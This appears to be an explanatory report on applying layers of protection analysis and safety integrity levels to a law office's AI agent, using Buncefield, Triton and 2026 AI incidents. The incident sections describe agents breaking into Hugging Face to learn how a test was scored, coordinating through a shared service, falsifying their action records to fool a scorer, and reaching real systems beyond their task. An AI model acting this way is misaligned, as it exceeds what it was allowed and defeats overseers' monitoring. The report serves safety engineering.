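| Gate that stops nine runs in ten | Once in 50 years | $300,000 | $6,000 a year |
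| Daily cap | Once in 5 years | $16,000 | $3,200 a year |
| Both | Once in 50 years | $16,000 | $320 a year |

The averages don't show how often losses happen or how large each one is. With only the gate, the office may go decades without a loss and then lose everything in the account, whereas the cap alone will probably leave it with a few smaller losses that it can survive.

In a layers of protection analysis, the analyst should treat a loss of up to $16,000 and a larger loss as separate scenarios. The cap counts as a layer only against the larger loss, which can happen only if the cap fails. It should not reduce the calculated frequency of wrong payments, just as a bund around a petrol tank should not reduce the calculated frequency of leaks.

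### Delays, permissions, rate limits and backups

A holding period gives people time to cancel a payment, but it protects the office only if somebody checks pending payments before it ends. If a colleague checks at nine every weekday morning, a 24-hour hold on a payment made on Friday evening ends before anyone sees it. The hold should last at least 72 hours to cover the gap between Friday's and Monday's checks, and longer over public holidays. The bank should also send its alert somewhere the agent cannot access, because an agent that manages the office's mailbox might file the alert away before a lawyer reads it.

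A document service can let the agent read and add files but not delete them. This makes deletion rarer, but editing has to be restricted just as tightly, because replacing a contract with a blank page has much the same effect as deleting it. As with any narrow credential, the service itself has to enforce the restriction.

A rate limit reduces the number of harmful actions an agent can take in a given period. If the mail provider accepts only 30 messages a day from the agent's account, a hijacked agent cannot send 5,000 client files in separate messages in an afternoon. It could still pack hundreds of files into one attachment, so the provider should also limit the amount of data, though the first wrong message would still get through.

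Backups make a deletion less harmful, provided the agent's account can add copies but not remove them. The office has to keep old copies for longer than it might take to notice a problem. If it keeps copies for 30 days but takes 45 to notice that a file is damaged, the good version is gone. If the backup system discards its oldest copies when it is full, the agent can also push out the good copies by saving enough new ones. The office can test its backups by restoring a few files on another machine and opening them.

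### What the bank learns and what no cap can recover

These safeguards need a little private information. A bank sees the payee, the amount and the date, so a payment to a toxicologist shortly before a trial reveals something about the case, even though the bank never sees the lawyer's letter. Strictly speaking, this is outside monitoring of a small part of the agent's work, but it seldom tells the bank anything extra, because the bank would see the same payment if a lawyer made it. A new service that checked the agent's payments for the office would expose this information to another outside party.

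Small permitted actions can also add up. At $2,000 a day, an agent could pay out the whole $300,000 in 150 days if nobody noticed. A monthly cap of $10,000 would slow this, but a thief could still take up to $120,000 in a year. Physical limits have the same weakness. A robot arm can ruin every sample in a laboratory through a series of gentle movements that each stay within its force limit.

Limits on size help least against leaks of confidential information. A bank can sometimes recover a payment and a backup can restore a file, but nobody can make an opposing lawyer forget a memo they have read. The calculation for one misaddressed file therefore includes no reduction for a daily message limit.

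The office can still limit the size of a larger leak by restricting what the agent can read. If a document server on a separate machine gives the agent at most 20 files a day, a hijacked agent can leak no more than 20 on the first day, plus any copies it kept from earlier work. The server only has to count the files, so nobody outside the office needs to see them.

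## Failures of protection in industry and with AI agents

A cap at the bank or a gate on the mail server helps only if it still works when it is needed. Accident reports are the best record of how safeguards stop working in daily use. The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had a gauge, three alarms, a separate shut-off and a bund to contain spills, and all of them failed.

### The padlock at Buncefield

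On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. According to *Buncefield*, the 2011 account of the causes by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, so the control-room screen showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. The three alarms took their readings from the same gauge and did not sound. Supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm, and nobody looked more closely. The separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did neither, and at 5:37 petrol began to pour out of vents in the tank's roof.

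Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers saw the vapour cloud and told the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. The bunds leaked fuel and firefighting water through their joints.

The switch failed because a padlock was missing. The switch had a test lever, which the crew raised to simulate a full tank. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, because the manufacturer also sold the design for detecting low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle between tests, but the contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, seems to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the crew could leave the lever in the lower position after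 a test, or it could fall there, and the switch would be disabled.

After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below the middle. This is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember to use it. A law office that turns off its recipient list to load new names runs the same risk as the crew at Buncefield. Having the list turn back on automatically after ten minutes would serve the same purpose as the pin.

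Although the gauge and the switch had separate sensors, they were not fully independent, because Motherwell looked after both and the same managers failed to keep track of faults in either. According to the Competent Authority, staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, a rate of about 50 times a year. That is more than 500 times the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume for an ordinary control system. If an analyst had assumed one stuck gauge in ten years and a switch with a PFD of 0.01, the calculation would have given

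*0.1 a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year*

or one overflow in a thousand years. At 50 a year, the same switch would allow one every two years unless somebody noticed the stuck gauge first. The supervisors evidently did notice most of the time. They often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and did not always record the fault, so the operations manager never learned how often it happened.

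The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know this. Auditors had checked that the depot had safety procedures, but not whether anyone followed them. The supervisors had doubts about the equipment. They had brought in a small alarm clock to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one had asked for a second high-level switch.

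### Errors in the calculations that followed

After the explosion, a joint group from industry and the regulators suggested that fuel depots use layers of protection analysis to decide how reliable their shut-offs had to be. Operators sent their studies to the Health and Safety Executive, which passed 15 to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven in detail, chosen to cover different kinds of site.

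Most of the 15 studies came from consultants, and most contained figures that were unsuitable or very uncertain. Human error was the main contributor to many of the frequencies. One study set a single target of one in a million for environmental, financial and safety risks together, without making clear what was supposed to happen only once in a million. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different values for an uncertain figure, and it varied just one figure. For the law office, changing only the PFD for the recipient list changed the result tenfold.

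The reviewers also found that some studies handled dependence between causes and layers inconsistently. This mistake is easy to make because the credit a layer should get depends on the cause. If a stuck gauge starts the overflow, alarms that use the gauge should get no credit. If an operator starts it by opening the wrong valve, the gauge still works, so its alarms may get some credit. An analyst who copies one list of layers to every cause will be wrong for at least one of them.

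Some studies also made the initiating events look too rare by splitting an event into several smaller mistakes, giving each a probability, and multiplying them as if they were independent. Suppose a tank overfills only if a supervisor picks the wrong tank (1 in 100), misjudges the free space (1 in 100) and later fails to check the level (1 in 10). Multiplying these invented figures gives one overfill in 100,000 deliveries. But a supervisor who has confused two pipelines, as the supervisors at Buncefield may have done that night, is likely to make all three mistakes, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

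Chambers and colleagues did not check the companies' information, so they could not tell how well the figures matched the sites. They still thought most studies had reached a sensible conclusion, because the consultants generally recommended a high-integrity shut-off. A poor calculation does less harm when it supports adding a safeguard than when a company uses it to avoid one.

### A safety controller as a target

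The switch at Buncefield was disabled by accident, but in 2017 attackers deliberately targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malicious software that researchers named Triton. These controllers were the logic units of the plant's automatic shut-offs. Although they were separate from the ordinary control system, engineers could reprogram them over a network, and the attackers got into a computer with this access. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block remote changes, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed them.

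The attack came to light because some of the controllers detected a fault during the intrusion and shut the plant down, as their designers intended. After a similar shutdown about two months earlier, staff had assumed an equipment problem and made repairs without discovering the intruders. The United States later blamed a Russian state research institute for the attack.

A PFD of 0.001 for such a controller describes how often it fails by chance. The figure does not apply once an attacker can switch the controller off and then cause the dangerous condition. An office has the same weakness if its recipient list is on a separate machine but anyone on the network with the password can change it. Requiring somebody to turn a key on the machine itself before changing the list would help, provided that person turns it back afterwards.

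### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, and had turned off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The isolation layer should have contained the agents. Each ran in its own closed environment with no direct internet access. But all of them could fetch software through one package service, and OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for it.

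*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

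Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined the attack. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Counting each agent's restraint as a separate layer would have badly overestimated the protection, because the agents shared training, circumstances and a channel through which one could persuade the next.

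OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time, but the tests continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
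| 4–5 July | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic | Staff found an intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | A new alert concerned OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in |

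Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff did treat the crash in early July as a security incident and closed the known holes. But they left many agents dependent on one service, and the agents found another way through it. Like freeing the gauge at Buncefield, the repair removed the symptom but not the cause.

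Hugging Face was the first to notice the incident, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort security alerts and look for connections between them. Its staff then had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on hosted models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own servers. A company that can run a capable model locally therefore has an advantage in an emergency, and doing so also keeps stolen passwords from passing through anyone else's systems.

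When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents after finding credentials from Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, and the alert of 27 June reached staff without stopping anything. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. A small office needs that second measure even more, since it may have nobody on call at night.

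On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. As with Triton, the threat could reach the safeguard meant to protect against it. OpenAI now calls for controls that are independent of one another and is putting two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest tests.

### A false assumption in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, although its instructions were to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

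Isolation should have worked here too. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment, which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding. Neither company had checked for this. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had no barrier to defeat.

The false assumption that Claude had no internet access weakened several layers at once. The two companies saw no need to test the isolation or watch the runs live, and Claude, whose prompt said it had no internet access, treated real systems as part of the exercise. Claude's own caution might otherwise have been a partial backup. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

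Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. The newest, an internal test model, stopped by itself, but only after breaking into one company's system. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and an analyst could not estimate a PFD from them.

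One outside safeguard did act when Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry. The registry's own security system removed the software after about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. Like a bank's daily cap, this check limited the harm but did not prevent it.

The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so an earlier review could have found evidence sooner. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

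Days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute had its own incident. According to its report, which Willison quotes, agents directed sustained, unsanctioned activity at real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July, but did not succeed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model was Mythos 5 and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so network isolation was not one of the layers that could have stopped the activity.

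These cases are useful as evidence about the people and equipment around the models. Organisations with specialist security staff overlooked an open connection for months and let a test continue after an alarm. The cases are poor guides to how often an office's agent will cause trouble, because the developers and the institute had set their models to attack computers and had removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

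### Local agents that contacted invented addresses

On 26 October 2026, the AI company Cohere published a record of odd behaviour by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to InsiderLLM, the model was supposed to write a rule for detecting suspicious downloads, but instead tried to upload a short test text to an address on Alibaba's cloud service that nobody had given it. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, making this the only case described here in which isolation worked as intended.

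Home users had been seeing something similar since August, often without such a barrier. One user counted 16 requests to invented Alibaba addresses in a single session with a related Qwen model, and another recorded 367 attempts. In a third report, an agent running an unnamed model requested 11 such addresses, and one request included a fragment of the file the agent was working on. The user checked all 11 requests and found no passwords or other secrets, and the requests returned only error pages.

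Nobody outside Alibaba knows the cause. The addresses look like entries from an internal tool's logs, so the model may have learned them from training data that Alibaba failed to clean. Cohere also raises the possibility that the model was deliberately built to contact Alibaba, but says it cannot tell which explanation is right. Cohere sells competing models, but it published the record and a script so that others could check. Leftover data seems the likelier explanation, since a deliberate channel would be of little use if it led to error pages.

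Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. If the law office's agent handles 2,000 tasks a year and each takes thirty calls, that makes 60,000 calls and

*60,000 × 0.00001 = 0.6 a year*

or at most about one attempt every 20 months. The home users' logs suggest that the rate can be far higher with other versions of the model or other kinds of work.

The evidence for harm from personal agents is often much weaker. Agent Community's *Trust Boundaries Define Agentic Era* (2026), a newsletter, repeats a social media post about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. According to the post, an OpenClaw agent in Australia cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to move its own user up the waiting list. If this is true, the layer that should have prevented it was probably the gym's booking system, which should not let one member cancel another's reservation. The newsletter is too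 weak a source to establish whether this happened or who noticed. The 290 reports about agents and lost or damaged files are a firmer basis for judging everyday harm.

### What an office would have noticed alone

OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so these agents had no outside monitoring either. But both companies could read every log, and neither owed a client a duty of confidentiality that prevented it. It is therefore unclear which of the same signs an office of a dozen lawyers would have seen.

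| Case | What revealed it | Who noticed | In an office without outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unusual activity on the victim's servers | Hugging Face | Only if the victim traced it back |
| Earlier misuse of the package service | A crash | OpenAI's staff | Somebody would notice the crash, but might just restart the server |
| Claude's access to three organisations | A search of old logs | Anthropic, up to three months later | Only if somebody had a reason to search |
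| Qwen's invented addresses | Strange entries in a log | Home users and Cohere | Only if somebody read the log |

The person who receives a misaddressed memorandum is the most likely to notice the mistake. In much of the United States, professional rules require a lawyer who receives an obviously misdirected document to tell the sender. This would help the office discover a leak to the opposing side, though too late to prevent it. If the memorandum went to a stranger's abandoned mailbox, whether by mistake or because an attacker had arranged it, nobody would alert the office.

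The office's own log may be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents in their data had falsified parts of their own action records, usually as small trials of a method. The agents' reasoning showed that the falsification was meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors receive. Neither account explains the difference, because they came out on the same day and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. An office would be wise to assume the worse case and take its record from the mail server, which logs what was sent.

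### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who tested separately written programs with Knight, has argued for decades that describing accidents as failures of one barrier after another, as the discussion above does, misleads engineers. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she contends that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Adding barriers or making each part more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

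One of Leveson's examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all settings unchanged if anything went wrong. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and before it had fully turned up the cooling water. The computer froze the settings, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. No part had broken, but leaving the settings unchanged, which was safe at most times, was dangerous when the catalyst had been added and the cooling water wasn't fully turned up.

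The agent incidents support this view well. OpenAI notes that its agents first built their message board with the credentials it had given them and without exploiting any flaw. The package service was never designed to isolate its users from one another. Each component worked as intended, so a LOPA that began with a list of possible component failures would not have included two agents leaving each other messages. Similarly, the pump that probably ignited the vapour at Buncefield had started when it was supposed to.

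Leveson wants engineers to start with control instead, by asking which actions would be dangerous in which circumstances and what information each person or program needs to avoid them. For the law office, this would show that the mail server needs information about deadlines before it holds back a court filing, a requirement that a list of failure probabilities would not reveal.

Defenders of LOPA can fairly reply that it was never meant to find interactions. It is one of several methods and starts from scenarios that a hazard study has already found. Once the office knows that its agent can confuse two clients, it still has to decide whether one safeguard is enough, and LOPA's rough multiplication helps it do so.

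Leveson's criticism of the probabilities themselves is harder to answer. A probability for software or management is often little more than a guess, and the gauge that stuck 500 times as often as analysts may assume suggests how wrong a guess can be. It makes sense to look for dangerous interactions first, and to calculate probabilities only for scenarios where there are actual counts to use. The law office, for example, can count wrong addresses, but it cannot yet count the ways two agents on one server might influence each other.

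### The cases that never become reports

An incident gets reported only if somebody notices it, understands it and is willing to publish. The regulators investigated Buncefield for more than four years and gathered evidence for a criminal trial. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company chose the questions with them, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and could remove unpublished information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and acknowledge that they made some editorial choices with other companies' possible reactions in mind. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. Their account is valuable, but it describes the agents much better than the failed safeguards.

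More incidents go unreported because nobody notices them than because developers don't publish them. Anthropic found its three incidents because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, and other developers may have similar records that nobody has searched. People are also more likely to notice crashes and deleted files than copied files.

Suppose that agents in a group of offices cause 10 crashes and 40 quiet leaks in a year, and the offices notice and report nine of the crashes but only two of the leaks. A reader of those reports would conclude that leaks make up less than a fifth of the incidents, when they actually make up four fifths. The offices might then spend their money on backups, which do not prevent leaks.

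The same problem affects an office that looks only at its own record. If it has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each leak, the chance that it has noticed none after *n* leaks is 0.9ⁿ. After ten leaks, the office still has a 35 percent chance of having none on its record.

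## How much testing an integrity claim needs

Deliberately testing a safeguard with wrong addresses gives better evidence than a record without leaks, because the tester knows how many wrong addresses went in and can count how many got through. A short formula gives the number of tests needed to support a claimed miss rate. A safety integrity level (SIL) also depends on how the safeguard was built and who assessed it.

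### What a SIL claim includes besides a number

Most software failures are systematic. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, repeats the standard definition of a systematic failure as one that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, procedures or documentation. If the recipient list contains the wrong person named Wong, it will fail in the same way on a new server. There is no reference table of how often programmers misread rules.

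IEC 61508 sets rules for developing safety functions. Developers have to write down what the function must do, test it against those requirements and review the effects of every change, using stricter methods for higher safety integrity levels. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that the choice of methods rests on engineering judgement. The methods probably prevent mistakes, but there is little evidence that moving up one level cuts software failures tenfold.

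Somebody other than the builders must then assess the result. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the level rises: a separate person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 needs a separate organisation. In the law office, a lawyer who did not set up the list would be independent but would probably not know enough about software. An outside assessor is more realistic, and confidentiality is hardly an obstacle, because the assessor can read the program, its change history and tests that use invented clients without opening a real file.

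### From clean tests to a miss rate

Suppose the list misses a share *p* of wrong addresses. It blocks one test address with probability 1 − *p*, and it blocks *n* independent ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a list as bad as *p* must have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through the whole test without a miss:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

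*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

For a miss rate of 0.01, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the office needs 299 clean tests. The number of tests needed is approximately 3 ÷ *p*.

If the list misses one address during the test, the office can still support the same claim with a longer test. The condition then has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

*(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05*

| Miss rate to support | Tests with no misses | Tests with one miss | Tests with two misses |
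|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one miss raises the number of tests needed by almost 60 percent, and allowing two about doubles it. Before testing starts, the office should decide how many misses to allow. If it plans for 299 tests and extends to 473 only after seeing a miss, a list with a miss rate of 0.01 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

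The office will usually want to repair the gap that caused the miss. Because the repaired list is a different list, the count goes back to zero and the office needs 299 new addresses. Retesting the old ones would show only that it had fixed the gap it already knew about.

A list also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that misses exactly one address in 100 will fail the test 19 times out of 20, and one that misses one in 1,000 will still fail about a quarter of the time.

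### Testing the recipient list

The law-office calculation first used a miss rate of 0.01 for the recipient list, then used 0.1 because evidence for the lower figure was lacking. Supporting the lower figure requires 299 tests, which would take 30 years of ordinary use because the agent picks only ten wrong addresses a year. The thousands of correctly addressed files don't count as tests, since they give the list nothing to block. Even the 29 tests needed to support a miss rate of 0.1 would take three years.

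A tester can instead try the list on invented mistakes and finish in seconds, but the result depends on which mistakes the tester invents. A separate list for each case allows everyone involved in that case and blocks everyone else, so if the tester makes up 299 strangers, it will block them all. But if one in ten of the agent's real mistakes is a mix-up between two people on the same case, the true miss rate is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that the test seems to support.

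A SIL claim would need slightly more tests than the table shows. At ten demands a year, the list is in high demand mode, so the limit applies to failures per hour. At that workload, the upper limit of SIL 1 corresponds to a miss rate of 0.00876, which takes 341 clean tests to demonstrate. SIL 2 takes 3,419. If the agent's workload doubles, both test counts double, even though the list is the same.

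Testing two safeguards separately takes far fewer tests than testing them together. The office could support a failure rate of at most 0.01 for the list with 299 tests and at most 0.1 for the second person with 29, then multiply the two rates to get 0.001 from 328 tests. Supporting 0.001 directly would take 2,995 wrong addresses, none of which gets past both safeguards. Multiplying the separate results, however, assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

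### Two assumptions that agents strain

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 300 messages by wording each of 30 mix-ups ten ways, a gate that checks only the address faces just 30 distinct tests. Passing all 30 supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 0.095, whereas passing 300 independent tests would support a limit of 0.01. Agents' real mistakes also come in clusters, since one wrong address book entry can misdirect many messages.

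It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. TR 5469, which India reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), calls this a key assumption of statistical evaluation. Suppose one in 100 of the agent's wrong addresses belongs to somebody else on the same case, so the list's miss rate is 0.01. The office then installs a new model that makes fewer mistakes overall but confuses people on the same case more often. The share rises to one in 20, which raises the miss rate to 0.05 even though the list has not changed. New kinds of work can also raise the miss rate. The rule gate in Yang's study missed 13 percent of dangerous actions overall but more than half of those in cloud and database work.

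An attacker who finds one gap will send every message through it, and the miss rate for those messages is 1, however many random tests the gate has passed. Clean tests therefore support an estimate of the miss rate only for honest mistakes.

TR 5469 suggests giving rare but serious events a larger share of the test data than they have in real use. This is a good way to find gaps, but the office must then adjust the measured miss rate to reflect real use. If half the test consists of same-case mix-ups and the list misses only those, the raw miss rate is 0.5. If such mix-ups make up one in 100 real mistakes, the rate in use is closer to 0.01. The office can make this correction only if it knows what share of real mistakes are same-case mix-ups.

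Privacy limits testing most when the aim is to measure how common each kind of mistake is. If 500 offices used the same gate and its maker could read their logs, the maker would have 5,000 wrong addresses a year to study. If 500 of these belonged to somebody else on the same case, the maker could estimate the true share of such mix-ups at between about 9 and 11 percent. An office that sees one such mix-up among its own ten mistakes can say only that the share is probably between 0.3 and 45 percent, and it may never notice the mix-ups that its list lets through. TR 5469 recommends recording data from real use "if conditions allow", but they often don't for a local agent. The offices could still pool their figures by recording only whether each wrong address belonged to a stranger, another client or somebody on the same case.

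### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

For a safeguard that runs continuously, the equivalent calculation gives about 3 ÷ *λ* hours without a failure, where *λ* is the claimed rate of dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit of SIL 1 then requires 34 years of running without a failure, and that of SIL 2 requires 342 years. This time can be split across identical devices, so 100 of them could accumulate the 342 years in about three and a half years.

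Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software. They also find that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly testers have been finding and fixing faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

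Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for *t* years without failing, and nobody had any reason beforehand to think one failure rate likelier than another. The chance that it runs for another *s* years without failing is

*t ÷ (t + s)*

If its operating record is the only evidence, a system that has run for ten years without a failure has only a one in two chance of running ten more without one. Being 99 percent sure about the coming year requires 99 years without a failure. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

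These arguments do not rule out the rates an office needs. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and miss rates of 0.1 and 0.01 are modest by the standards of aviation. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, demonstrates that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that it will not be practical in all. Where it is possible, an organisation that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In the law office, for example, following every rule for building the list would not reveal how often the agent confuses two people on the same case.

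### Keeping a layer simple enough to check completely

The best way to deal with the limits of testing is to build a safeguard small enough that engineers can prove it always follows its rule, or test every possible input, instead of relying on a sample. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper by Johnson and Butler, argues that formal proof is practical only if designers plan for it from the start. Reliability analysis likewise needs a small number of interacting components that fail in simple ways.

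Suppose the law office has 300 open cases and 4,000 people in its address book, which makes 1.2 million combinations of case and recipient. The NOMOS gate needed about three microseconds per decision, and at that speed a program could try them all in under four seconds. The test would need no confidence level and no assumption about which mistakes are common, because it would cover every combination.

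Free-form e-mail would make the gate very hard to check completely. An address can be hidden in a copy field, include a display name that looks like another address, or use foreign letters that resemble Latin ones, so the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. The office could have the agent submit only a case number and a contact number, and have the gate look up the address. A gate that accepts only those two numbers is far easier to check completely.

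A complete check still has two gaps. It compares the program with its rule, so it cannot detect a rule that is wrong or too broad, such as when the list includes the opposing lawyer. It also covers only one version of the program and its data. Adding a contact changes the data, but the check takes four seconds, so the office can repeat it every time.

The same approach does not work for a model judge. Its input is a whole message and its context, so nobody can test every possible input, and its rule exists only as billions of learned numbers. According to TR 5469, many established software tests work poorly or not at all on such models, because a trained model's structure does not match the structure of the problem. Adding training examples to correct one fault can change how the model handles other cases.

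### SILs as labels

In a well-known 2000 paper, *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, the British safety consultant Felix Redmill criticized standards for deriving safety integrity levels (SILs) in different ways and explaining them poorly, which leads people to read too much into them. A SIL begins as a target. Following the methods for that level gives grounds for confidence, but it does not measure the system's actual failure rate.

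A label can also be correct and still mislead. Suppose an assessor confirms that a gate meets SIL 2 for the function "send a file only to contacts approved for its case", with a 0.005 chance of failing at a demand. If 5 percent of the agent's wrong addresses belong to approved contacts, the gate's miss rate for misdirected files is

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.055*

This is eleven times the figure behind the label. The assessor made no mistake, because the function never included those addresses. An office buying such a gate should read the function's description before looking at the level.

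TR 5469 notes that developers can use existing safety standards to review the ordinary code that runs a neural network, but the model itself probably needs other methods or has none that apply. A vendor could therefore cause confusion by advertising certified software when nobody has been able to certify the judge model it runs.

SILs are still worth keeping despite this, because the process behind them would have prevented several faults described earlier, such as a shop's rules that checked for conditions no customer could meet. For a small gate, written requirements and a review of each change are worth having even if nobody awards it a level.

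### What the standards bodies recommend

TR 5469 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The second arrangement suits a local agent. The report describes a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, that uses no AI and keeps a system within safe limits. It warns that overly simple limits can restrict the AI so much that it only imitates the limiter and is no longer useful. An agent that may write to only one address would have this problem.

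The report assigns AI components usage levels according to their role. A component that makes safety decisions, such as a model judge, is level A1. A component that is outside the safety function but affects it, for example by changing how often that function has to act, is level C. If a sandbox or similar barrier prevents the component from affecting the safety function, it is level D, and existing methods of risk reduction apply whatever kind of AI it is. For the other levels, the committee knew of no adequate methods for what it calls Class III technology, meaning AI that is not covered by existing standards or any known substitute for them.

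The law office's agent seems to belong at level C, because each wrong address it produces places a demand on the gate. Putting the gate on a separate machine and limiting the number of messages at the mail server would bring the agent closer to level D. The difference between the two levels matters because a large language model is hard to place above Class III.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises the report for treating AI as a model that answers queries from an ordinary program. In adaptive flight control, a neural network helps steer the aircraft, and its commands affect the next sensor readings. Ladkin excludes large language models from the discussion, but an agent has a similar loop, because each action changes what it reads next. The wording Ladkin quotes differs from the published text, so part of the objection may concern an earlier draft. Ladkin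 also points out that IEC 61508 has no techniques for software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial.

The IET advises that in many cases "a deterministic rule-based protective layer will be required" to keep an AI component within safe limits. It thinks testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI system meets even the least demanding failure rates in current safety standards, and it wants analytical arguments as well. Twenty-nine clean tests support a miss rate of 0.1 only if they come from the right distribution, which is hard to guarantee for an AI component.

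TR 5469 offers information and contains no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements. It has three parts:

- Part 1 sets the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project entry, they will also cover conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system.
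- Part 2 gives guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, explains that a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series.
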